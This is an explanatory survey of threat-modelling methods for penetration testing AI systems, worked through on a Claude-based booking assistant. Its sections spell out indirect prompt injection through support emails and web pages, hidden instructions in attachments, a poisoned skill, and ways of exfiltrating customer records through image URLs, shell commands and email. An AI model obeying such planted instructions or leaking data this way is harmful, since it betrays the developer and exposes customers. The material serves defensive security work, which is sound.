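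The blogger reviewed the main assets and wrote a short entry for each significant threat, with its STRIDE category, the existing defence and a "red team opportunity", meaning a test to try. The suggested test makes an entry useful even where a defence exists. For example, the system downloads its training images over an encrypted connection, so the threat of someone altering them on the way is listed as mitigated. The test is to check that the code verifies the server's certificate.

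This left nine scenarios that the blogger wanted to build attacks for. Three involve finding or making pictures that the model misclassifies. In the others, an attacker steals the model, plants a backdoor in the model file, denies having changed that file, compromises a software library, alters the training images, or plants a backdoor in the notebook that holds the training code. The blogger planned to carry out the attacks in later posts, starting with a brute-force search for misclassified pictures through the public interface.

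The method probably helped most with the repudiation scenario, in which someone could replace a model and deny it because nothing in the system would prove who had done it. The blogger notes that people often forget repudiation, and recommends finding at least one threat in every category for each asset. The proposed test was to replace the model and see whether anyone could tell.

Some threats dropped out for reasons specific to Husky AI. Attackers can't poison it by uploading mislabelled pictures, because it doesn't learn from uploads. The model file is a low-value secret, since the blogger would have published it if GitHub accepted files that large. The blogger had both built the system and modelled its threats, so these facts were easy to establish. An outside tester would have to ask the owner or find out by testing.

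### The booking assistant

The following illustration applies STRIDE-per-element to one route through the booking assistant, from a customer's email to the database and back. It is not a result from Van hamme and colleagues, who used a different method on the assistant.

The route has two outside parties (the customer and Claude), two processes (the gateway and the shell), one data store (the database) and eight data flows. The table gives 43 questions for these thirteen elements. Some of the answers are:

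| Element | Threat | How it could happen here |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Spoofing | Someone poses as another customer and asks for that person's bookings |
| Incoming email | Tampering | Someone alters a message on its way to the gateway |
| Gateway | Elevation of privilege | Text in an email leads the assistant to act with the developer's rights |
| Claude's reply | Tampering | A customer's text shapes the command that the reply contains |
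| Shell | Repudiation | Nobody can show whether the developer or an email prompted a command |
| Database | Tampering | The assistant changes or cancels other customers' bookings |
| Database | Denial of service | A very heavy query stops the website and payments |
| Outgoing email | Information disclosure | A reply contains other customers' records |

The most important row is elevation of privilege at the gateway, which is indirect prompt injection. Asking about tampering with incoming email does not reveal this threat, because the message arrives exactly as the customer wrote it. An analyst who has never heard of prompt injection could see that the gateway treats email as text to answer and conclude that customers can't gain any rights.

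Claude itself gets only two questions because Anthropic runs it, which makes it an outside party. Jaal and Bahsi found the same problem in the earlier study, but here the classification is correct. The analyst therefore has to find the threat in what Claude receives and returns. The row for Claude's reply is essential, and a tester who merged Claude and the gateway to save time would lose it.

The repudiation row covers proof of who did what, which none of Van hamme and colleagues' nine scenarios concerns. They rated the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability. If an email made the assistant delete bookings, the developer would need that proof to work out what had happened. A tester could send an email containing a harmless instruction and, if the assistant obeyed, check whether any log linked the resulting command to the email.

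The six categories are less helpful with accidents because they mostly describe what somebody does on purpose. An analyst could answer all 43 questions without considering that the assistant might misunderstand the developer and corrupt bookings by itself.

### The objection that the lists are too long

The 43 questions cover one route through a small system. Shostack reports that a typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements. The blogger behind Husky AI says engineers commonly complain that the tool produces too much noise. The method produces this noise by design. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, every data flow is at risk of tampering, disclosure and denial of service, even if the team doesn't care about those threats.

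Defenders reply that a team can quickly dismiss most of the threats on the list. It can merge similar elements inside one boundary and put most of its effort into exposed flows. In the sales example, Hernan and colleagues say that blocking updates to the list of salespeople may not matter much if the sales force rarely changes. But they advise against guessing which risks the customer can tolerate, so someone has to ask the customer.

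This reply is more convincing for a design team, which can spread the work over months, than for a tester with ten days. A tester would do better to make the full pass on the most exposed routes and use STRIDE-per-interaction for the rest. Experiments are needed to show whether the extra questions find more of the important threats.

A long list can also hide how its items connect. The theft of customer records through the booking assistant needs elevation of privilege at the gateway, disclosure from the database and disclosure in an outgoing message. The list has these as separate entries, and any one may look minor. Hernan and colleagues admit they cannot show that components that each resist a threat will still resist it when connected. The analyst has to connect the entries by following the data through the diagram, and the method has no step for this.

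### The objection that the categories do not fit learned behaviour

An evasion attack involves only an input that the system accepts, with no stolen password or broken access control. Shostack wrote on the Shostack + Friends Blog in 2020 that he would not expect a STRIDE analysis to discover such attacks unless the analysts had special training.

People who do know the attack disagree about where it belongs. Marshall and colleagues compare it to elevation of privilege, and Jaal and Bahsi treat it as tampering. The blogger behind Husky AI had trouble placing it and settled on spoofing, but the appendix to the same post lists it under tampering. Hernan and colleagues tell readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology". That is reasonable for the list of threats, because a threat needs to appear only once for someone to test it. But if experts file the same attack under three headings,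 the headings are unlikely to suggest it to a beginner.

Shostack based the table on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues software updates, and in 2008 he expected other organisations to extend or replace it. ASTRIDE's extra letter is one such extension. Another remedy is to add information to the diagram. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends documenting how each adversary could influence the model, with the same care that testers give to logins and network access. For example, a member of the public might write prompts or upload files, and an insider might edit a knowledge base or the labels on training data.

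On a data-flow diagram, these would be labels on the arrows leading to the model. An inventory that records who can write the text the model reads already supplies them. For the booking assistant, such a label on the incoming email would make the gateway's elevation of privilege much harder to miss. Labels would help less with an attack such as adding faint noise to an X-ray. They would show who can change the image, but the analyst would still have to know that a change too small for a doctor to notice can reverse the model's answer.

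## The case for matching the inventory against catalogues of known attacks

Analysts can use a catalogue to learn about attacks they have never heard of, like the one on the X-ray model. Researchers discovered most attacks on machine learning one at a time and described them in papers that few penetration testers read. A catalogue collects these attacks, so a tester can look for them without knowing the literature.

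Even a well-chosen team has trouble listing threats from memory. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif et al., 2024) describes a study in which four experts modelled the threats to a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Two came from conventional security, one from AI security and one from data science. They had to gather information about threats by hand from industry reports and academic papers before they arrived at 44 threats. A lone tester with ten days can't repeat that work for every client.

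Catalogues also let specialists use each other's knowledge. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) gives the example of a hardware engineer who knows that disturbing a chip can briefly change a model's parameters while it runs, but not what an attacker would gain. The engineer can use a catalogue that lists what each attack requires to find that this change is enough for evasion.

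### What the catalogues hold

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) organises its list of risks by the parts of a system. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic system into nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm (which runs the trained model) and outputs. It identifies 78 risks in these components and labels each one. For example, "raw:8:looping" is the risk that a model's output later returns as its input. The paper repeats a rumour that this happened to Google Translate when it trained on web pages it had translated itself.

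Their top ten risks are:

1. adversarial examples (evasion)
2. data poisoning
3. manipulation of a system that keeps learning while in use
4. a compromised base model that somebody else builds on
5. leaks of confidential training data
6. untrustworthy data sources
7. results that nobody can reproduce
8. overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and handles new data badly
9. faulty encoding of data
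10. tampering with outputs

Some of the 78 risks can arise without an attacker, because McGraw and colleagues deliberately included design mistakes. In January 2024 BIML published a second analysis that adapts the list to large language models.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, arranges its ATLAS catalogue by the stages of an attack, with a column for each of the attacker's goals, or "tactics", such as getting in, staying in and taking data out. Each column lists techniques for reaching that goal, with links to defences and case studies. ATLAS is growing quickly. It had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) page, and 84 in November, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now publishes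 updates monthly, so testers should note which release they used.

Since September 2025, each ATLAS technique has also had a maturity grade. "Feasible" means the technique worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" means it worked in a red-team exercise or against a realistic system, and "realized" means attackers used it in a real incident.

OWASP publishes two lists of ten risks, one for applications built on language models (the 2025 edition) and one for AI agents. More than 100 industry experts contributed to the agent list, which came out in December 2025 and covers problems such as attackers hijacking an agent's goal and insecure communication between agents. The entries in both lists are short and broad, and they reflect what OWASP's contributors consider most important across the whole field.

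The OWASP AI Exchange is a longer guide that separates threats that arise through use of the system, threats during development, and conventional attacks on the running system. The reader finds the relevant threats by answering questions such as who trains the model, who runs it, and whether the application retrieves documents. If a supplier trains the model, most development-time threats are the supplier's responsibility, but the customer still has to consider whether the model could be malicious.

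### Breaking attacks into required capabilities

Catalogues describe attacks in general, so someone has to work out which are possible in a particular system. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel do this by comparing what each attack requires with what an attacker could obtain.

They sort the things an attacker might want to reach into eight asset types: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, the results of that validation or monitoring, and hyperparameters (settings such as the model's architecture and learning rate). An attacker can have nine capabilities over an asset:

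| Kind | Capability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Inspect | Read all of it |
| Read | Partially inspect | Read some of it |
| Read | Indirectly inspect | Infer something about it from its effects |
| Read | Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it |
| Write | Make arbitrary changes | Change any of it |
| Write | Make limited changes | Change some of it, or only in certain ways |
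| Write | Influence | Affect it through something else |
| Write | Contribute | Add to it without being able to read the rest |
| Block | Withhold | Prevent access to it |

"Contribute" access matters most for machine learning. Someone who can add to a training set or a prompt, but can't read or change the rest of it, can still carry out some poisoning attacks or prompt injection. In ordinary security, being able only to add records seems to give an attacker little power.

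In the first of the analysis's two phases, the analyst goes through the system's vulnerabilities and lists the capabilities that each could give an attacker over each asset. This list is the *adversary footprint*. Analysts can't inspect components from elsewhere, such as a pre-trained model, so they record and justify their assumptions about them. For example, they might assume that a large company's model is harder to tamper with than an anonymous upload.

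In the second phase, the analyst lists the minimum capabilities that each known attack requires. A *backdoor attack* fails unless the attacker can both contribute training examples that contain a trigger, such as a faint pattern, and later make limited changes to inputs to insert the trigger.

The feasibility check then puts a threat in scope if, for every (asset, capability) pair it requires, the footprint contains the same asset with an equal or stronger capability. A stronger capability is enough because, for example, someone who can make arbitrary changes to a dataset can also contribute to it. Threats that pass go on one list with the vulnerabilities that allow them, and threats that fail go on a second list with the unmet requirement as the reason.

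This saves work when either side changes. When researchers publish a new attack, the analyst breaks it down once and compares it with the existing footprint. The analyst can reuse the breakdown for other products because it doesn't depend on the system.

The published algorithm combines every attacker's capabilities into one footprint, although the paper advises recording which attacker has which. Matching against the combined footprint can mark an attack as feasible when it needs both an employee's access to the training data and a customer's access to the inputs, even if no one person has both. Testers can avoid this by making a separate footprint for each threat source and a combined one only where two people could plausibly cooperate.

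Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate the method on a document-search system and a coding agent, but they don't measure how many threats it finds or misses. They were still building their collection of broken-down attacks when they wrote the paper. A tester who adopts the method now may therefore have to break down many of the attacks alone, which takes some of the specialist knowledge that a catalogue is supposed to replace.

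### Querying an annotated diagram

Von der Assen and colleagues automated a simpler kind of matching in a tool called ThreatFinderAI. The user draws the system from a set of 72 shapes, each standing for a kind of AI asset. The shapes carry machine-readable labels, so the diagram also serves as an inventory. The tool looks up the assets in catalogues from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE ATLAS, and returns the threats that apply to each asset's category and stage in the system's life cycle.

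In one trial of the tool, a law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters from customer and case data. Its main concern was the confidentiality of customer data. The tool found ten assets in the diagram and showed the four relevant to this concern: customer information, case files, the model's input and its output. For customer information, it suggested six threats from the AI Exchange. The firm wouldn't train a model on this data, so the analyst filtered out development-time threats. That left three: leaks through the prompt, sensitive data in the output, and theft from the system that stores the customer records. The firm already faced the risk of theft, so the analyst concentrated on the other two.

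This list is short and usable, but the filtering probably removed something important. The analyst set the case files aside because they came from an outside service and their secrecy wasn't critical to the firm. But the model reads those files, and outsiders may have written some of the text in them, so they are a possible route for indirect prompt injection. That threat isn't on the remaining list. Filtering by what the owner wants to protect can remove the places where an attacker would get in.

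The researchers also asked seven people without security expertise to recreate the clinical platform's threat model with the tool. The experts who had made the original model judged that four of the seven found all the relevant threats. One of the four was a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI. The tool's catalogue held 96 threats, including all 44 from the experts.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Nobody attempted the task without the tool, and the experts, like the tool's designers, had compiled their list from published sources. The participants also had to discard less relevant suggestions, and the paper doesn't report how many they kept by mistake.

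### Which entries apply to the booking assistant

The following table applies OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications to the booking assistant. The judgements are illustrative and based on the configuration Van hamme and colleagues describe.

| OWASP entry | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Stays | Customers and web pages supply text that Claude reads |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Stays | The assistant can read the live database and send messages |
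| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Stays | The email plugin comes from the user community |
| Data poisoning | Mostly drops out | The developer trains no model, though false entries could enter the assistant's memory |
| Improper output handling | Stays | The shell runs commands from Claude's replies |
| Excessive agency | Stays | Nobody has to approve a command |
| System prompt leakage | Undecided | The description doesn't give the system prompt's contents |
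| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Undecided | These affect software that searches text by meaning, and the memory search may work this way |
| Misinformation | Stays | The assistant could send customers false answers in the developer's name |
| Unbounded consumption | Stays | A heavy query could stop the website |

Seven entries stay, so the filter removes little, as one would expect from a list of broad risks written for this type of application. The tester can use the undecided entries to work out what to ask the developer.

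BIML's list shrinks much more. Anthropic handles four of its nine components (dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation), so their risks become assumptions about a supplier. McGraw and colleagues expected the risks of their generic system to apply to almost any specific one. For a developer who rents a model, many of those risks exist but are out of reach.

Some of the remaining BIML entries fit the assistant surprisingly well for a list from 2020. The looping risk applies because the assistant's replies can enter its memory and influence later answers. Another entry, "raw:7:text encoding", covers systems that expect simple characters and receive others. Van hamme and colleagues describe a modern version, in which a customer uses characters that take up no space on the screen to hide instructions in an email attachment.

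For ATLAS, MITRE has already done part of the matching. In February 2026 MITRE (2026) analysed four reported attacks on OpenClaw, the assistant's software:

- *Exposed control interfaces.* A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet and could read the credentials stored behind them. This entry stays only if outsiders can reach the developer's workstation.
- *A poisoned skill.* Researchers put a hidden malicious instruction in a skill, an add-on that OpenClaw users share. They exploited flaws in the sharing site's interface to make it look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. The same concern applies to the email plugin.
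- *A malicious link.* One click could let an attacker change OpenClaw's settings and run commands on the computer. Security teams track this flaw as CVE-2026-25253, so a tester needs to know which version of OpenClaw the developer runs.
- *A malicious web page.* Hidden text on a page made the model run a script, which then planted lasting instructions for later sessions. This stays because the assistant browses the web.

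"Escape to Host", a technique in MITRE's analysis, means breaking out of a sandbox onto the computer itself. It does not apply to the booking assistant, which has no sandbox. Marking the entry only as "not applicable" would make the system look safer because it lacks a defence, so the note should record that commands already run on the workstation.

The capability check keeps prompt injection on the list and removes a backdoor attack by a customer. Customers control their own emails, so they can add to the text that Claude reads. To get other people's bookings, they also need to read some of the assistant's output, which they can do because it sends them replies. A backdoor would also require them to add to Claude's training data, which they can't do if Anthropic doesn't train on the emails. Removing the backdoor attack therefore depends on the inventory's entry on how the provider uses data.

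Some feasible attacks don't belong on this list. For example, a customer who can email the assistant meets the basic requirements for model extraction, but the model isn't the developer's secret, and anyone can query Claude directly.

### Entries too vague to test

In *Threat Model Thursday*, a review of BIML's list on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack couldn't tell which issues belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage", since insecure storage also threatens confidentiality. The list also mixes things an attacker could do, things that could go wrong, and consequences such as legal trouble. The entry for tampering with raw input data is called "trustworthiness". He concluded that the list was more useful as an analysis than as a tool for analysing other systems.

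He called these problems "challenges, not fatal flaws", and thought that someone could build a tool around the list's core. Two products have since used BIML's framework. IriusRisk built a library for its threat modelling software on it, according to Dark Reading's *IriusRisk Brings Threat Modeling to Machine Learning*. Agile Stationery's *Elevation of Machine Learning (ML) Security Card Game* uses it for a deck of 68 cards with suits for dataset, model, input and output risks. The cards make the risks easier to use in a meeting, but they don't clarify the vague entries.

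Shostack also suspected that the list would work better for specialists in machine-learning security than for engineers or general security staff. If he is right, the list is less useful to non-specialists, who most need a catalogue. He pointed out that someone could test this by watching each group use it.

Defenders of catalogues can reply that an entry is only a starting point and that matching makes it specific. "Improper output handling" is too general to test on its own. In the booking assistant, it could mean that a customer sends an email that gets Claude to include a command in its reply, and the shell runs that command. The tester gets the idea of looking there from the catalogue and fills in the details from the diagram. OWASP covers the testing itself in a separate AI Testing Guide.

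Overlapping entries also need pruning. MITRE's OpenClaw table gives the same weakness (web results, messages and skills that inject instructions) for prompt smuggling, drive-by compromise and prompt injection, so a tester who counted these techniques separately would list one problem three times.

### Attacks that nobody has catalogued

MITRE's work on OpenClaw also shows how catalogues fall behind. The investigation added seven new techniques to ATLAS. A tester who matched the booking assistant against the previous release would have found no entries for them, although researchers had already carried out the attacks.

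MITRE has tried to shorten the delay. Cunningham and Dotter describe the monthly releases and a new type of rapid report on major incidents, such as the OpenClaw investigation. This helps with reported attacks, but attackers' unpublished techniques will still be missing from the catalogue.

The asset-centric method gives a better answer, because the footprint is useful even without a matching attack. Suppose a tester in 2021 had written down that strangers could contribute to the text a model reads and that the model's output could start a program. Those two facts together would have looked worth testing, even though no catalogue had an entry for prompt injection. However, the tester would have found them by studying the system, which is an argument for using catalogues together with a diagram, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend.

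The maturity grades in ATLAS measure published evidence, so a new technique may have a low grade because nobody has tried it outside a laboratory yet. A tester who filters out everything below "demonstrated" will remove speculative attacks, but also some that a capable attacker could soon use.

### When a list passes for an assessment

Saying that a system "was tested against the OWASP Top 10" can make the testing sound more complete than it was. Ten entries leave a lot out, and a tester can tick one after trying a single version of the attack. For example, a tester could tick prompt injection after trying it only through the Telegram channel, even though customers reach the assistant by email. Van hamme and colleagues object that the OWASP and NIST resources mostly describe classes of problem and don't trace a path through a particular company's system. They first decide which harms matter,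 then use catalogues only as a source of possible techniques.

McGraw and colleagues would probably accept the criticism, since they present their list as a baseline and write that each design deserves its own analysis. The danger is that teams will be tempted to stop at the baseline because completing the checklist makes the analysis seem complete.

The asset-centric method rules a threat out of scope only when the attacker can't meet a named requirement. Recording that requirement lets a reader challenge the decision. For the booking assistant, the entry for a backdoor attack by a customer would read "out of scope: customers cannot add to Claude's training data". If the provider's terms changed so that customer emails could enter the training data, the tester would know to reopen this decision.

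## The case for starting from harm and working backwards

Some practitioners prefer to start with the harm. A tester who starts from a diagram or a catalogue finds attacks first and then has to work out how much each one matters.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from possible downstream impacts and working backwards to the paths an adversary could take to reach them. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues belong to Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations by October 2024. In their experience, this approach is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from attack strategies.

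Impacts are often hard to anticipate, so Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest considering what the system can do and where people use it. The setting matters because the same model might help people write short stories or might summarise patients' records, where an error or a leak would do far more damage.

Asking what the system can do may shorten the list of risks to test. Larger models can often read text in encodings such as base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and symbols, so an attacker can try giving them malicious instructions in that form. A small model may not understand the encoding. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such a model "capability constrained" and think testing it for encoding attacks would probably waste resources. Greater capability can also add risks to the list. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally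 followed instructions better, which makes a model more helpful but may also make it easier to persuade to ignore its safety training.

The booking assistant runs on Claude, a large commercial model, so encoded instructions stay on its list of attacks to test. If the developer switched to a small model, a tester could first send it harmless encoded text and drop this kind of attack if the model couldn't read it.

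Bullwinkel and colleagues base their advice on experience and don't compare operations that began from impacts with operations that began from attack strategies. Microsoft's general guidance also starts with assets, including the safety of users who may act on the system's output.

### The red team's ontology

The team describes every attack with the same set of components, which it calls an ontology. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate it with a copilot, an assistant built on a language model, that summarises a user's email:

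| Component | Meaning | Email copilot |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole model or application that the team tests | The copilot |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods, and the exact steps to repeat it | The scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to output a malicious link |
| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | Language models often fail to separate the system's instructions from the user's data |
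| Impact | What happens downstream | The user clicks, and the link steals data or installs malware |

Impact is the last component, but the team starts planning from it. A tester of the copilot could start with "malware on the user's computer" and ask what would persuade the user to open a malicious link. A summary from a trusted assistant could do that, so the tester then asks who can influence the summary, which includes anyone who can send the user an email.

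The team still uses catalogues and matches its tactics and techniques to MITRE's wherever it can. The ontology adds the actor and the impact, which depend on the system and so can't come from a catalogue entry.

An attack often passes through several components before it does harm. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language rare in training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that ran those functions. Running the script let them take private user data. Someone who started from the stolen data and followed the steps back would see why the function names mattered.

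### Attack trees

Security analysts have worked backwards from a goal since long before language models existed. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a way to diagram this reasoning, with the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of achieving it on the branches below.

Schneier's example is a safe. To open it, an attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly beforehand. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it. This is an AND node, because the attacker must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination in it.

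The analyst gives each lowest branch a value, such as its cost, and passes the values up the tree. For costs, an OR node takes the value of its cheapest branch, since the attacker can choose, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches. The analyst can then find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, or remove the branches that a particular attacker couldn't use. Bored students studying a system's security are unlikely to try blackmail, for instance, but organised criminals might.

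In the example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the safe's combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, raising the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to the next cheapest option, presumably hiring thugs to make threats. Defending one branch therefore helps only until another branch becomes the easiest.

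Attack trees can also correct mistaken ideas about where a system is weak. People who used the email encryption program PGP worried about the length of its keys. Schneier drew a tree for reading someone's encrypted message and found many ways that were easier than breaking the key and that a longer key would not prevent, such as recording what the person typed.

*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of related methods, reports that every method based on threat trees starts with a feared event at the root. Some then trace its causes, and others trace its consequences.

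### From a tree to a full procedure

An attack tree needs a root, and Schneier's article gives little help with choosing one. PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, builds a longer procedure around that choice. Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana presented it in a book in 2015. *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a textbook chapter, describes its seven stages:

1. Define the objectives, including those of the business and any legal requirements.
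2. Define the technical scope.
3. Break the application into its parts.
4. Analyse the threats.
5. Look for vulnerabilities, with methods that include penetration testing.
6. Connect threats to vulnerabilities in attack trees.
7. Work out the risk to the business.

VerSprite, UcedaVélez's firm, argues for the method in *PASTA Threat Modeling for Security Architecture*. It says that checklist-based reviews reveal which controls are missing but not what an attacker would do or how much a successful attack would cost. The firm has a commercial interest in that comparison, but Van hamme and colleagues, who have no product to sell, make a similar complaint about catalogues.

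The order of the stages is awkward for someone planning a penetration test, because the trees come after the vulnerability analysis. A tester could draw rough trees first and correct them as results come in.

*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach to a general machine-learning pipeline. It sets security objectives, maps the points where an attacker could reach the pipeline, and draws attack trees against the objectives. Two of the objectives are to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the trained model and to "prevent system from misuse". The second does not specify which misuse matters, and it would be hard to narrow without a particular system and an owner to ask.

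### The question for the owner

MATRA, the method that Van hamme and colleagues applied to the booking assistant, supplies both. After drawing the diagram and listing the assets, the analyst chooses the threat sources worth considering. The analyst then asks the owner how badly the business would suffer if a given source compromised each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The owner answers on a three-point scale. Low means limited disruption and an easy recovery. Moderate means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes effort and extra resources. High means major disruption, large financial losses or serious damage to the company's reputation, with a long recovery or none.

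The answers become *impact scenarios*, each with an asset, the property it loses and the concrete harm. The booking assistant has nine:

| Asset | Harm | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| API credentials | An attacker obtains the keys | High |
| Messaging accounts | Customers or contacts receive messages that nobody authorised | High |
| Workspace files | Source code or passwords leak | High |
| Memory | An attacker plants entries in long-term memory | Moderate |
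| Production database | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High |
| Production database | Customers' personal details and bookings leak | High |
| The assistant | A changed setting weakens its security controls | High |
| Production database | Booking or invoice records become wrong | High |
| End users | Customers receive phishing messages from the assistant | High |

Van hamme and colleagues keep a threat source only if it has a believable motive and a way to reach the system. Four remain:

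- *A malicious customer*, with low technical capability, who can send instructions through the support email. They consider this the most realistic attacker.
- *A competitor*, with moderate capability, who wants the customer database or the source code and can use email or a web page that the assistant reads.
- *An opportunistic outsider*, with low to moderate capability, who leaves instructions on web pages in the hope that an assistant will find them.
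- *An accident*, which has no motive or capability.

Impact ratings are the same for all three attackers, because a leaked database harms the developer equally whoever took it. The attackers' capability matters later, when the analyst estimates likelihood.

### How a customer could steal the records

The paper's worked example combines the malicious customer with the leak of customers' personal details and bookings. This scenario is the root of the tree. The attacker must achieve both of the objectives below it, which are to manipulate the model and to get the data out.

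Van hamme and colleagues place techniques from the catalogues, such as indirect prompt injection, below each objective, and attack vectors from the diagram, such as a support email, below each technique. The customer hides instructions in an attachment, and the assistant can read them, look up other customers' records through the shell and send those records out in a single turn.

The analyst rates each vector in two steps:

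1. Compare the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector requires. A customer with low capability gets a High match for an easy vector, a Moderate match for one of medium difficulty and a Low match for a hard one.
2. Estimate how likely the vector is to succeed against the existing defences. With no relevant defence, this is High.

A lookup table combines the two ratings. If the match is Moderate, the combined rating equals the second rating. The ratings below for getting the data out assume a Moderate match, because only a Moderate match rates an undefended vector High and a blocked one Low, which is needed to fit the published results.

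| Objective | Vector | Default | Container sandbox | Sandbox, email allow-list and output sanitisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the model | Hidden instructions in a support email | High | High | High |
| Get the data out | Shell command that sends it to a web address | High | Low | Low |
| Get the data out | Email through the message tool | High | High | Low |
| Get the data out | Image in a Telegram message | High | High | Low |
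| Get the data out | Link in a Telegram message | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The image is the least obvious vector. The assistant includes a picture in its Telegram message to the developer and writes the stolen records into the picture's web address. The developer's Telegram app fetches the picture automatically, which sends the address and the records in it to the attacker's server. The link works the same way but is rated lower because the developer has to click it.

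The analyst gives each objective the likelihood of its highest-rated vector, because the attacker will choose the easiest one. The scenario then gets the likelihood of its lowest-rated objective, because the attack fails if either objective fails. Schneier's tree of costs likewise takes the cheapest option at an OR node, but it adds up the costs of the parts at an AND node. One dispute about how to rank the list is whether the lowest rating is a fair substitute for that sum.

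The score comes from a risk matrix that multiplies likelihood by impact, counting Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3. Scores range from 1 (very low) to 9 (very high). The impact here is High because leaking personal data has legal consequences.

In the default configuration, both objectives rate High, so the score is 9. The sandbox that Van hamme and colleagues consider doesn't lower it. Their container cuts the shell off from the internet, but they assume that the assistant can still reach the database, which it needs to do its job. The shell command no longer works, but the message tool runs outside the container and Telegram still fetches pictures, so the attacker moves to the next easiest branch.

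Two more controls bring the score down to 3. An allow-list limits which addresses the assistant can email, and output sanitisation removes or rewrites web addresses that contain encoded data before the message reaches Telegram. Every route for leaking data then rates Low, even though the customer can still manipulate the model. The developer can't block the support emails, because the assistant's job is to read them.

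The allow-list may be rated too highly as a protection. The assistant answers support email, so the list has to include customers' addresses, and the attacker in this scenario is a customer. The attacker could therefore inject instructions to include the records in the reply. A tester should try this before accepting the lower score.

The single score also hides partial progress. The sandbox closed one of four vectors, but the score didn't change. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend looking at all feasible vectors, not just the easiest, so the owner can see several comparable ways in.

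The same reasoning gives a score of 9 for a competitor who wants to stop the booking platform. The competitor puts an instruction on a web page that the developer asks the assistant to research. The assistant runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking, which leaves the database no capacity for customers. Limits on query time and cost reduce the score to 3, but the container doesn't affect it, because the assistant needs the database even when it runs inside the container.

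### Harm without an attacker

Starting from the outcome makes it easier to notice accidents. An analyst who begins with "booking records become wrong" has to consider every cause, including the assistant's own mistakes. Working through the STRIDE categories is less likely to turn up such mistakes.

In the example by Van hamme and colleagues, the developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. No attacker is involved, but the assistant writes a valid database command that omits the condition that the bookings must be unpaid. The command cancels every booking older than 90 days, customers receive wrong notices, the payment software tries to refund completed transactions, and the reports show false revenue.

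This tree also has two parts, which are conditions rather than objectives because nobody intends an accident. The model must make a mistake, and the mistake must take effect. Capability doesn't apply to an accident, so the analyst estimates how often the model would make the mistake on its own and rates that Moderate. They rate the second condition High because the assistant can change any record without approval. The lower of the two ratings is Moderate, which combined with a High impact gives a score of 6.

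Giving the assistant a read-only database account would reduce the score to 3, but the assistant could then no longer cancel bookings. Another control on their list keeps this feature by having the database hold each change until the developer confirms it. The Moderate rating for mistakes is a judgement that isn't based on measurements. Testers could improve on it by giving the assistant similar requests many times on a copy of the database and counting the errors.

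The actor in the Microsoft red team's ontology can be an ordinary user because the team also takes accidents seriously. In one operation, testers talked to a chatbot while posing as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. In another, they asked an image generator for office scenes without mentioning anyone's gender, produced 50 images for each prompt, and recorded the genders shown. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone tricks the system into producing it.

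### Harms nobody thought of

An attack tree covers only the harms at its root. *Attack Trees* (Shostack, 2014), a chapter with the same title as Schneier's article, warns that an analyst without the right roots can miss whole groups of attacks. The branches can also be incomplete. A tree for a safe might leave out pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer, and the analyst couldn't spot the omission from the tree alone, because there is no way to know how many branches it should have.

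The booking assistant's analysis has gaps of both kinds. The impact table marks accidental disclosure from the database as not applicable. Yet the assistant looks up bookings and answers customers by email, so it could confuse two customers with similar names and send one of them the other's details. Because this harm has no rating, the analysis includes no scenario or tree for it. Van hamme and colleagues also acknowledge leaving out privacy-specific analysis, which might have led them to question the routine transfer of customers' emails to Anthropic.

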